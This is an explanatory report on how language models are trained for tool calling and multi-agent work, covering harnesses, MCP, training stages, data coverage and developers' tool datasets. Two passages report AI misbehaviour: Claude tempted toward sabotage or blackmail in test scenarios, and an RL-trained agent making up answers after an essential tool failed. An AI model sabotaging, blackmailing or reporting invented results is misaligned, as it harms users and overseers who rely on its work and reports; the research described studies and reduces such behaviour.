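# Training-data coverage of tool use and multi-agent collaboration in language models

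## How language models learn to call tools and work with other agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, query a company's database or move a file. Over the past five years or so, developers have made this possible by giving models *tools*, which are software functions that a model can request by writing a message in an agreed format. Search engines, code interpreters and web browser controls all serve as tools. A model that works through a task by making a series of these requests is usually called an *agent*. Some products put several agents on one task, with each reading what the others write.

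Language models learn to call tools and work with other agents during training, when developers give them examples of tool use or reward their successful attempts. This training can cover only some of the tools, formats and partners that a model will later encounter. Anyone who connects a model to their own software therefore has reason to ask how much its reliability depends on what the training covered.

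### One tool call from start to finish

Take a question about the weather. Before the conversation starts, a developer describes the available function in a *tool schema*, which gives its name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Most systems write the schema in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and place it in the prompt. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, works through a temperature function whose schema comes out roughly like this:

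```json
{
  "name": "get_current_temperature",
  "description": "Get the current temperature at a location.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City, Country"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location", "unit"]
  }
}
```

The model never receives the code behind the function, so these names and descriptions are all it has to go on. When a user asks for the temperature in Paris, the model writes:

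```json
{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}
```

This is a *tool call*, ordinary output that the model puts between markers to set it apart from prose. The model added France, which the user had not mentioned, and it chose Celsius because the developer's instructions asked for the local unit.

The function has not run yet. The *harness*, the software around the model, finds the call in the output, runs the function and gets back the value 22. It adds that value to the conversation as a tool result, then runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model writes that the temperature in Paris is 22°C. Because this output contains no call, the harness shows it to the user and stops. A larger task takes many rounds of this loop. A coding agent may read files, edit them, run the tests and read the error messages before it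 writes a final answer. The full record of such an attempt, including the reasoning, calls and results, is called a *trajectory*.

A model can make a mistake at any turn of the loop. It may answer from memory when it should have called a tool, pick the wrong function from its *toolset* (the tools that the task offers), invent a value for a missing argument or misread the result. It also has to write the call in a format that the harness can parse, and formats vary. The JSON layout above is the "Hermes" style, which Qwen's *Function Calling* recommends for the Qwen3 models. In the examples in Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, Gemma 4 produces something closer to `call:get_current_temperature{location: London}`, with special marks around the text values.

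### Harnesses and the Model Context Protocol

Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, counts as harness everything on the model's side of the system except the weights: the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the loop that runs tool calls, the permissions, and the rules for cutting or summarising a context that has grown too long. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands are well-known examples. Because the same model can behave very differently in each of them, Lambert treats a benchmark score as a result for the model and harness together.

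Tools have a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A company can offer its service to agents by wrapping it in an MCP server. Any application with an MCP client can then send the server a `tools/list` request to receive the tools' schemas, and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. The specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), also defines the format of results and distinguishes two kinds of error. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, from which models seldom recover. A departure date in the past produces a tool execution error, and the application should pass the error message to the model so that it can correct the date and try again.

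The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Previously, a server could use the connection to keep track of something like a shopping basket. Now it returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into each later call. The maintainers regard this as a gain, and write in Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) that a model can combine such identifiers across tools in ways that hidden session state never allowed. However, some of the bookkeeping now depends on the model writing the identifiers correctly.

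Whoever writes an MCP server chooses the names, descriptions and arguments of its tools, so two servers for the same service may give a model quite different tools. MCP also leaves open how the model writes its call, since the harness translates that into a `tools/call` request. A tool can therefore follow the standard exactly and still be unlike anything in a model's training data. Anthropic's advice to developers suggests that this matters. The company publishes fixed schemas for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because its training included thousands of successful trajectories with exactly those signatures. Anthropic gives no measurement to support this claim.

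### The early datasets

The first datasets for tool use are only about three years old but already outdated. Schick and colleagues released Toolformer in 2023, using no human demonstrations. They prompted a model to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, executed the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier for the model to predict. They then trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls. Its few tools included a calculator, a calendar and a translation system. The model learned to use them from the training text rather than from a schema in the prompt, so adding a tool required more training.

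ToolLLM, from the same year, aimed for breadth instead. Qin and colleagues gathered more than 16,000 real web APIs and had ChatGPT write both the requests and the solutions. ToolAlpaca, by Tang and colleagues, was much smaller, with roughly 3,900 examples from some 400 tools. Language models played the user, the assistant and the tool, so the tool results were plausible generated text rather than the output of real tools.

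Training practice has since moved towards environments that execute the calls. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how the data progressed from single function calls to longer trajectories, and then to interactions with a simulated user or working MCP servers. An environment is a small software system, often a container with a file system, some services and a set of tests. The agent's calls change the environment, for example by deleting a file, and the tests can then check whether the agent completed the task. Lambert describes the supply of such environments as the bottleneck for current training, because someone has to build each one and make sure it is neither trivial nor impossible.

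### What each stage of training can teach

Developers train a model in stages, and it can learn about tools in several of them. The longest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Much of that text is about tools, such as manuals, documentation, and code that calls other code. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, credits large-scale pretraining with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Without that ability, a model could not use a schema for an unfamiliar tool. The survey also questions whether a model acquires stable notions of action and observation in pretraining or fits surface patterns that break when conditions change.

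Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining corpora, including the one for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, usually contain almost no agent interactions. Length is part of the difficulty for software work in general, because Nemotron models are pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, while a code repository with its history can fill hundreds of thousands.

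Many developers now add *mid-training* to supply some of what is missing. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final training, typically one of intermediate length with more specialised data. The NVIDIA team's version mixes repositories, code changes and build logs with about 10% agent trajectories. To see what the trajectories contributed, the team trained one small Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens of the full mixture and another on a mixture without trajectories, then gave both the same subsequent training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software bugs, the model solved 59.7% of tasks without any mid-training, 60.5% with the mixture that excluded trajectories, and 63.5% with the full mixture. Each figure comes from a single training run,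 and Singhal and colleagues warn that a difference of one or two points may be noise, so the 0.8-point gain without trajectories is weak evidence that the other data helped.

Jiang and colleagues studied general tool use in finer detail by varying only the mid-training data of a 4-billion-parameter model and keeping its later training fixed. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model writes correct calls, and τ²-Bench tests how well it serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

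| Mid-training data | BFCL, overall (%) | BFCL, multi-turn (%) | τ²-Bench, first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Web pages, PDFs and code | 42.3 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| The same, plus trajectories built from real tool interfaces | 47.6 | 18.8 | 4.2 |
| The same, plus exercises and trajectories written from the documents | 44.7 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 26.6 | 12.2 |

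Training on documents about tools did little by itself. Training on trajectories from real interfaces taught the model to write accurate calls but halved its success rate on customer-service tasks. Exercises and trajectories written from the documents raised all three scores, though the customer-service score rose by only about half a point. The full mixture raised each score the most. The model is small and its τ²-Bench scores are low throughout, so the customer-service results deserve some caution.

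*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. The model imitates example trajectories, most of them from a stronger model, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to token x_t given everything before it. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens that the assistant wrote and 0 for the rest, including tool results, because the model should learn to act on results, not make them up. When Singhal and colleagues left tool results unmasked during mid-training, the model scored 27.5% on SWE-bench Verified after SFT, compared with 37.8% with the mask. Lambert writes in *Tool Use and Function Calling* that SFT on trajectories teaches basic formatting and the choice of tools. But the examples follow the teacher's path, so the student gets little practice with the situations that its own mistakes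 create.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) provides that practice. The model attempts tasks in an environment, a test or rule grades the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task G times and compares each attempt's reward r_i with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

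*DeepDiver* (2025) explains that attempts scoring above the group's average get a positive advantage A_i and those scoring below it get a negative one. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. If four of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.94.

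Under this formula, a model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, because every advantage is zero. It therefore cannot learn to use a tool this way if it never uses that tool successfully. All tokens in an attempt also share the same advantage, so a clumsy call in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a good one. The results of RL therefore depend partly on the earlier training stages. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, RL in 526 synthetic environments raised the 4-billion-parameter model's BFCL score from 50.3% to 54.2% with mid-training, but barely changed it without mid-training (39.7% before RL, 39.5% after). On τ²-Bench, however, RL helped both with and without mid-training.

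### Several agents on one task

A *multi-agent system* consists of several model instances that exchange messages or divide work on one task. The instances may be copies of one model with different instructions, or different models.

In many products, a lead agent splits up the task and hands the parts to subagents. The harness often gives the lead agent a tool for this. The lead agent calls it with a description of the subtask, the harness starts a fresh model instance with its own context, and the subagent's final report comes back as the tool result. Most of the mechanics are therefore the same as in the Paris example. The hard parts are writing the description and judging the report, because the subagent has only that description to work from and the lead agent did not see the work.

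Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge of the others. They post to a shared discussion or message each other directly, and decide among themselves who does what. A developer might have one agent write code and another criticise it, or have several debate an answer. Each agent needs to keep track of what information the others have and what they have agreed to do, and to recognise when the discussion is finished. Unlike a function, which returns a value or an error, a peer can misunderstand a request, agree too easily, or duplicate work.

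Working with other agents is even harder when they have different owners. A shopper's agent may have to bargain with a retailer's, or two firms' agents may have to arrange a delivery. Neither owner can see the other's model, instructions or harness, and their interests may conflict. An agent therefore cannot treat the other agent's messages as instructions, as it would its own user's, or trust them as it might a subagent's report. It has to judge from the messages alone what sort of partner it is dealing with.

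## What coverage means and how a task can fall outside the training data

*Coverage* is the range of tools, interfaces, environments and partners in the training data, and how often each occurs. There is often no yes-or-no answer to whether the training data included a particular system. For a booking system, the data may include the same tools under other names, each of the tools but never together, or the tools in only three trajectories out of a million. Researchers call a task *out of distribution* (OOD) when it differs from the training data, but the label is of little use unless they specify how the task differs.

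Coverage is a property of the dataset, so two models trained on the same data have the same coverage even if one handles new tools far better. It also differs from the amount of data. A dataset can quadruple in size and cover nothing new if every added trajectory uses the same two tools. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) kept the training data for agents that operate phone apps at 2,000 trajectories while increasing the number of apps from 15 to 53. First-attempt success on apps outside the training set rose from 60.7% to 67.5%.

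Difficulty is harder to separate from coverage, because the two often rise together. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks by running real tools first and then writing questions that the results answer. Repeating this process makes the questions more elaborate. Between one round and three, the share of available tools that a sample of 4,000 tasks used rose from 58% to 92%, while a strong model's success rate on those tasks fell from 67% to 41%. If a student model learned more from the third-round tasks, either the broader tool coverage or the greater difficulty could be the reason.

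Quality concerns whether the examples are worth imitating. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude on invented scenarios that tempted it to commit sabotage or blackmail. Training on ordinary well-behaved responses reduced the rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that reasoned more carefully about the ethics reduced it to about 3%. Both sets of responses were to the same sort of scenario, so coverage hardly differed between them.

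### Absent, rare and recombined

A tool is absent if it never occurs in the training data and rare if it occurs only a handful of times. The cutoff for rare is somewhat arbitrary. For models that interpret sound, *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) labels a task out of domain if it has no matching training examples, sparse if it has between 1 and 1,000, and in-domain if it has more. In that training set, 1,000 examples made up only about 0.02% of the data.

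Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer a definition that makes coverage a matter of degree. Suppose the training data show a refund tool giving the same result whether a request identifies the customer by email or by account number. A learner could conclude that the two are interchangeable and handle a new request by swapping one for the other. An input x counts as covered by a dataset D if a chain of such swaps connects it to some training example, with at least k shared contexts in the data to support each swap:

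$$\mathrm{Cover}_k(D) = \{x : \text{swaps with at least } k \text{ supporting contexts connect } x \text{ to some } x' \in D\}$$

Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 examples of an artificial task in which the result of one lookup feeds another. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long they trained. On inputs with only a few supporting contexts, accuracy improved, but only late in training. They infer that rare combinations in real data are effectively outside coverage. But they designed the task to offer no other clue to the answer, and a tool schema in the prompt provides one.

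A task can fall outside the training data even when all its parts are in it, because their arrangement is new. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) illustrates this with letters. For a model trained on A P P L, P A L P is a new arrangement of known letters, while A P P Y contains an unknown letter. Similarly, an agent that has used a flight search and a calendar only in separate tasks may have to copy flights into the calendar. This is a different challenge from using a seat-map tool that was absent from its training data.

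A new sequence of steps may still compute the same function as one in the training data. For example, filtering a list of flights by price and then sorting it by departure time gives the same list as sorting first. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models on chains of text operations such as sort and filter. Models that had learned only from final outputs seemed to handle unseen chains, but mostly when a training chain computed the same function. Otherwise, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a test case is unseen only if it computes a function that no training example computes.

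### Six ways to depart from the training data

Chen and colleagues list five ways a tool task can differ from the training data: the task distribution, the tool pool, the toolset, the call protocol and the environment. A collaborative task can also differ in a sixth way, the partner.

| What changes | Example | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Task distribution (what users ask for) | Software repair, after training on finance questions | A familiar request in slang that leaves out the city |
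| Tool pool (every tool that occurs) | A hospital-records tool that was not in the data | A song search, after training on a product search |
| Toolset (what one task offers) | Two tools, after training with 15 to 50 per task | A new random selection, after training on thousands of random selections |
| Call protocol | A raw web request, after training on JSON function calls | The same JSON with `arguments` renamed `args` |
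| Environment | Files that the agent's calls change, after training on lookups | A familiar lookup that now returns an empty result |
| Partner | Another developer's model, after training with copies of itself | A copy of the same model in a different role |

Benchmarks usually change several of these at once. MedAgentBench, in which an agent works on a simulated hospital-records system, differs from the DIVE training data in all five of the original respects, so a failure there does not show which difference caused it.

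Some tasks are also hard to classify as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Every task in Chen and colleagues' test set offers a selection of tools that did not occur in training, yet they class that test set as in-distribution. This is defensible because nearly every training task had a new selection too, so the model had practised with new selections. They have a weaker case for counting the tasks in GAIA, HLE and BrowseComp, three benchmarks of hard questions, as new, because they used questions from these benchmarks, among others, as patterns when generating the training tasks. The patterns included no solutions, but the form of the questions was not wholly new.

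Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, instead group the ways a task can differ from the training data into changes in queries, actions, observations (what the tools return) and whole domains. The DIVE scheme has no obvious place for a familiar tool that starts returning errors or empty results, though this happens fairly often in practice.

Definitions of coverage differ most on how to treat a tool with a familiar function but a new name. In one test, Lv and colleagues replace a tool's name with a random identifier such as `Tool_2A3D` and keep its description. The tool is then absent from the training data if coverage is defined by name, but well covered if it is defined by function. They also do the reverse, keeping a tool's interface but changing what it does, so that a tool that multiplied by 0.5 in training now multiplies by 0.1. In another test,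 they reverse a dependency so that the agent must call tool B before tool A. A list of tool names would not show either of these last two changes.

Coverage can also be counted by function, but a model does not necessarily treat tools with the same function alike. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts `amazon.search_products` and `spotify.search_songs` in a single function class because both search. Fang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with RL on a collection of simulated apps, then examined its internal representations of tool calls. Calls to the same app lay close together even when they did different jobs, and calls that did the same job in different apps lay far apart.

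Working with partners is difficult because no schema describes how they will behave. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and may switch on a light, and the other has to guess the animal from the light. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. Researchers use *self-play* for agents working with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play* for independently trained agents working together. The problem is older than language models, and *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) places it in the earlier literature on "ad hoc teamwork".

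Partners also vary in what they can do. In the cooking tasks of *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent always succeeded with partners that did not adapt to it. It succeeded 89% of the time with adaptive partners that could all make every recipe, and 33% of the time when the partners' abilities differed. The category "other agents" is therefore too broad to be much use in describing coverage.

### Counting what a dataset covers

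To measure coverage, Chen and colleagues compared two sets of 48,000 trajectories. The same teacher model generated both sets, which include only attempts that reached the right answer. One set, Gen-DR, consists of research questions for an agent with web search and a browser. The other, DIVE, draws on finance, medicine, biology and academic research as well as general tools.

| Measure | Gen-DR | DIVE |
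|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | 2 | 373 |
| Distinct toolsets | 1 | 46,398 |
| Distinct sequences of tool calls | 1,231 | 25,084 |
| Distinct graphs of which call depends on which | 19,442 | 39,810 |
| Classes of graph shape, out of 222 | 65 | 153 |
| Different tools used per task | 1.71 | 3.26 |

Depending on the row, the DIVE set is about twice as varied or 46,000 times as varied. The largest figure is the least informative because the software that generated the tasks drew 15 to 50 tools at random for each one, which gave almost every task a unique toolset, but the agent used only about three of those tools. The unused tools may have taught the agent to pick the right tools from a larger set, which is useful but does not amount to 46,000 times as much experience.

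The row on graph shapes counts classes, which Chen and colleagues define by size, structure and whether the tools fetch information, process it or do both. Gen-DR, the narrower dataset, covers 65 of the 74 possible fetch-only classes and none that involve processing.

The number of tools in a dataset measures only part of its coverage. The DIVE set has 373 tools, but they all use one call protocol, the calls don't change the state of any environment, and the model has no partners to work with. Some of the tools also duplicate each other. For example, three of the medical tools suggest corrected spellings and differ mainly in which drug listing they use.

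Frequency is another gap, since a tool counts as covered whether it occurs once or 10,000 times. Chen and colleagues report that use of the DIVE tools has a long tail, with many tools rarely called. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents, deals with this through entropy, which measures how evenly the calls are spread. If p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, and there are n tools, a normalised entropy is

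$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Four tools used equally give H = 1. If 97% of calls go to one tool and 1% to each of the others, H falls to about 0.12, even though all four tools are still covered. A companion measure in *VISTA* applies the same idea to which tool follows which, so it detects an agent that always uses tools in the same order.

Neither number reflects the arguments that the agent supplies. *AgentAssay* (2026), which is about test suites rather than training data, defines tool coverage as the fraction of available tools that the tests call, and notes that one trivial call is enough for a tool to count as covered. If the same definition were applied to training data, a search tool that appeared only with one-word queries would count as covered, even for a user who needs date ranges and exclusions.

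Coverage also depends on what the model will have to do. Pruthi and colleagues measure it against a particular test, by comparing how often each pair of neighbouring operations (t, t′) occurs there and in training:

$$D_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{t,t'} P_{\text{test}}(t,t') \log \frac{P_{\text{test}}(t,t')}{P_{\text{train}}(t,t')}$$

The result is zero when the two distributions match, and grows as the test relies more on pairs that were rare in training. In the experiments, accuracy fell steadily as this gap widened. An equivalent measure for tool calls would show whether a model had been trained on the hand-overs that a given job requires, but calculating it requires access to the training data.

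For most commercial models, nobody outside the company has those data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100. Training data were among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights but averaged only 30. Chen and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so their counts describe the data they added but not what the model had already seen. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of familiarity, such as how strongly a model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens.

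### The coverage hypothesis

The claim that missing data make models unreliable at tool use and collaboration combines several claims. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Training data are thin or narrow in tool use and collaboration.
2. Models do worse where their training data are thin.
3. The failures that people observe in tool use and collaboration are of that kind.
4. Therefore, better coverage would make models more reliable.

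An inventory of training data could refute premise 1 by showing many varied examples of the tools and partners that models work with in deployment. The result may differ for each of the six respects, since a dataset can contain many examples of tools but none of partners.

Premise 2 would be doubtful if models did as well on rare cases as on common ones of equal difficulty. Difficulty has to be matched because an obscure tool may also be complicated. Results showing that wider exposure does harm would also count against the premise. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports that models shown a whole chain of reasoning could learn a wrong rule more easily than models shown one subproblem at a time. But "coverage" there refers to how much of a problem the model is shown, so the parallel with a wider range of tools is loose.

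Finding the same failures with tools and partners that training covered heavily would be strong evidence against premise 3. But the cause of a failure can be hard to identify, even in a controlled experiment. Lv and colleagues found that a model trained with RL would recognise that an essential tool had failed and then make up an answer anyway. They blame rewards designed as if every task had a solution. The training also included no unsolvable tasks, which is a gap in coverage. Adding some would require a reward for refusing them, so the fix would change the data and the incentive together.

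The modest reading of the conclusion is that adding a missing kind of case to the training data fixes the model's handling of that kind of case. Lv and colleagues' SFT results strongly support this. Before SFT, their model refused 12.2% of tasks that a fatal tool error had made impossible. After training only on successful trajectories, it refused 0.2%. When they included trajectories that ended in a refusal, along with other disturbances, the figure rose to 99.6%. Adding only the refusals raised it to 99.2%, so the other disturbances contributed almost nothing. But the added examples and the test both involved a tool that failed with no substitute. The more ambitious reading is that wider coverage also helps with cases that are still missing. The gain on unseen apps in *OpenMobile-2* is better evidence for that.

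Kutasov and colleagues apply a version of the hypothesis to conduct. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat without tools. They suspect that in agentic settings, where this training gave little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. As evidence, they report that conduct in the agentic tests improved faster when they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chat exercises, even though the exercises never required the tools. However, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, without tools, improved conduct as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, a result that counting tools or environments would not have predicted.

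## What tool-use and multi-agent data current models are trained on

The coverage hypothesis assumes that training data contain little tool use and collaboration, or only a narrow range of them. For tools, this was clearly true in 2023, when Toolformer learned to use only a handful. It is harder to defend now that developers train models on hundreds of thousands of tasks with tools. Published figures suggest that most of those tasks involve coding or web search and that models practice much less with other tools. The figures include very little work with other agents.

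### What four developers disclose

The AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), supervised fine-tuning was short and mainly taught response formats, the syntax of tool calls and some habits of reasoning. Most of the practice came from reinforcement learning, for which the company gathered several million candidate tasks, kept nearly one million, and had the model make more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

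The general tool-use tasks offered 1,107 different tools, with an average of 61.9 per task. In 59% of the tasks, the model also had to talk to a simulated user, and these conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. Half the time, the prompt contained every tool's full schema. Otherwise it contained only three tools, which let the model list the others, read their descriptions and call them.

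Reflection trained two models and later merged them. One went through the four-week run of 100 million attempts, which covered mathematics, science, code, terminal work, web search and office documents. The other was trained for helpfulness and safety in shorter runs, and only these included the general tool-use tasks with the 1,107 tools.

KAT-Coder-V2.5, from July 2026, is mainly a coding model. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 executable environments built from software repositories in 12 programming languages. A separate pipeline generated millions of candidate tasks for general tool use, and the team kept over 100,000 of them. The resulting trajectories average 15 tool calls. The team trained the model with RL in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, so that it would not depend on the conventions of any one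 harness.

In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a breakdown of the RL tasks shows how uneven the practice can be:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of total | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Real |
| Software repair | 24,667 | 29% | Real |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic |

Almost 95% of the tasks involve searching the web or working with code. The search tasks probably add little to the range of tools. Beam's search environments, for example, have two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages.

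The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports the largest number of tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and used language models to generate over 20,000 synthetic ones, in areas such as financial trading and robot control. The table below compares the four developers' figures. A dash means the developer's account of its tool data gives no total.

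| Model | Tools | Environments | Tasks or examples | Harnesses or formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection) | 1,107 for general tool use | — | Nearly 1 million for the main RL run | Two ways of presenting tools |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (KwaiKAT) | Hundreds of services | Over 100,000 for software engineering | Over 100,000 for general tool use | At least five harnesses |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | — | 1,827 synthetic, and tens of thousands for software repair | 85,267 for RL | — |
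| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Over 3,000 real and 20,000 synthetic | — | Tens of thousands of tool-use examples | — |

These figures can't be ranked because the developers count different things. Moonshot's 23,000 tools are descriptions, and a language model simulated the tools to generate training data. KwaiKAT counts services, each of which may have several tools. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, used 51 million sandboxes for RL. A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment, and training often opens a new one for each attempt, so this number probably reflects the amount of practice more than its variety.

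A model's training stages can cover different tools. Reflection sorted Beam's tool-use data into 27 categories and found that the open-source trajectories for SFT leaned towards consumer services such as weather, travel and shopping, while the RL tasks leaned towards databases, finance, customer records and law. Beam therefore learned to use some kinds of tool mostly by imitation and others mostly by practice.

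### Task first or tool calls first

Few developers could write 100,000 tasks by hand, so language models write most of them. One method, used in the Kimi K2 pipeline, begins with the request. The software draws a set of tools, generates an agent to use them, and writes tasks for that agent along with criteria for success. A simulated user talks to the agent while it works, and a language model judge keeps only the trajectories that meet the criteria. This method allows almost any request that a model can generate. However, the tools may be unable to fulfil the request, and there is no known answer to check the result against, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the judge.

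Other pipelines, like DIVE, begin with tool calls that work. DeepSeek builds its search questions in a similar way. An agent picks an obscure person, place or thing, explores it with search tools, and turns the findings into a question and answer. Several other agents then attempt the question. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the reference answer is verified as correct and every attempt is verified as wrong, which leaves hard questions with reliable answers.

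The *ASTRA* (2026) pipeline first builds chains of tools that could sensibly follow one another, then generates tasks that need those chains. It draws on 19,036 tool descriptions from 1,585 MCP servers.

For general tool use, DeepSeek goes further and has an agent build the whole environment. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent gathers data from the internet into a database and writes a set of tools for reading it. It then proposes a simple task and writes one program to solve it and another to check the solution. The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary calculation, so it can't query the database directly. If its answer fails the check, the agent revises the programs. The agent then gradually makes the task harder, adding tools when the existing ones no longer suffice.

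One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and that keeps the second day's spending within limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but checking one is easy. Of 50 tasks sampled from this pipeline, the DeepSeek model that helped generate them solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%.

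Building tasks from working calls or a working solution ensures that the available tools can solve every task. The data therefore omits requests that real users make but the tools cannot fulfil, and requests that depend on a record nobody entered. The Hangzhou task also gives the agent no practice in undoing a mistaken booking, because the agent never books anything. Fourteen of its fifteen tools look up information, and the last submits the answer.

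Both methods usually need an existing collection of tools. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) avoids this by generating multi-turn tool-use trajectories directly from ordinary text. The range of tasks then depends on what people have written about, so even a trade with no public software tools could supply examples. Models trained on these trajectories improved on tool-use benchmarks, which suggests that ordinary text contains more usable material about multi-step work than its format implies.

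### Real tools and simulated tools

Real tools return real results, including unexpected ones, but developers can use only the tools they can access. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) begins with every MCP server listed in Smithery, a public registry. It drops servers that require an enterprise purchase or a private key, then tries each remaining tool with realistic inputs and keeps those that return real data without errors. These rules are sensible, but they exclude much of what companies connect to agents, such as internal databases, paid business software and services that sometimes fail. The *ASTRA* pipeline also drops servers with fewer than three tools and converts the rest to a single call format, so the thousands of tools that remain give a model no practice with other formats.

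Real tools can also produce training data at scale. *TOUCAN* (2025) drew 1.5 million examples from real MCP environments. Running real tools reliably is harder. When the KwaiKAT team audited its early RL attempts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. Some of these failures reversed the reward, so the model could lose credit for a correct solution. The team eventually brought the share of affected attempts below 2%.

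Simulation, in which a language model writes the tool's results, avoids most of these constraints. *SynthTools* (2025) created 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments this way, about 67 times as many as in Beam's RL tasks. Qwen3 models trained on trajectories from these environments improved on several benchmarks, including some with real APIs, so at least some of what models learn from simulated tools transfers to real ones.

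KwaiKAT criticises simulated environments for returning made-up facts and failing to keep their state consistent. A simulated shop might confirm an order and, ten calls later, have no record of it. Moonshot's simulator addresses this by updating a stored state after each call, and it also produces some partial failures. Still, a simulator can reproduce only the tool behaviour that a language model would predict, so it will usually miss undocumented quirks, such as a date field that accepts only American-format dates. The *SynthTools* pipeline also discards tools that its simulator cannot imitate reliably, which may remove the tools whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

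A compromise is to write each tool as ordinary code on top of a local database, as DeepSeek's agent does. The tools then behave consistently and a program can check the outcome, but the database isn't updated as live services are. For this reason, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) keeps live services for web search, web scraping and access to code repositories, where results change over time, and combines them with coded and simulated tools. Moonshot likewise used real sandboxes for coding and simulated most other tools. Such mixtures are probably the best available option, though they only simulate companies' private software, if they include it at all.

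### What the filters remove

All these pipelines discard much of what they produce. DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. Reflection dropped terminal tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, reasoning that many such tasks are broken. Unsolved tasks are also useless to GRPO. But filtering them out also removes valid tasks that can't be completed, for example because a service is down. Lv and colleagues found that a model trained without such tasks made up answers when an essential tool failed.

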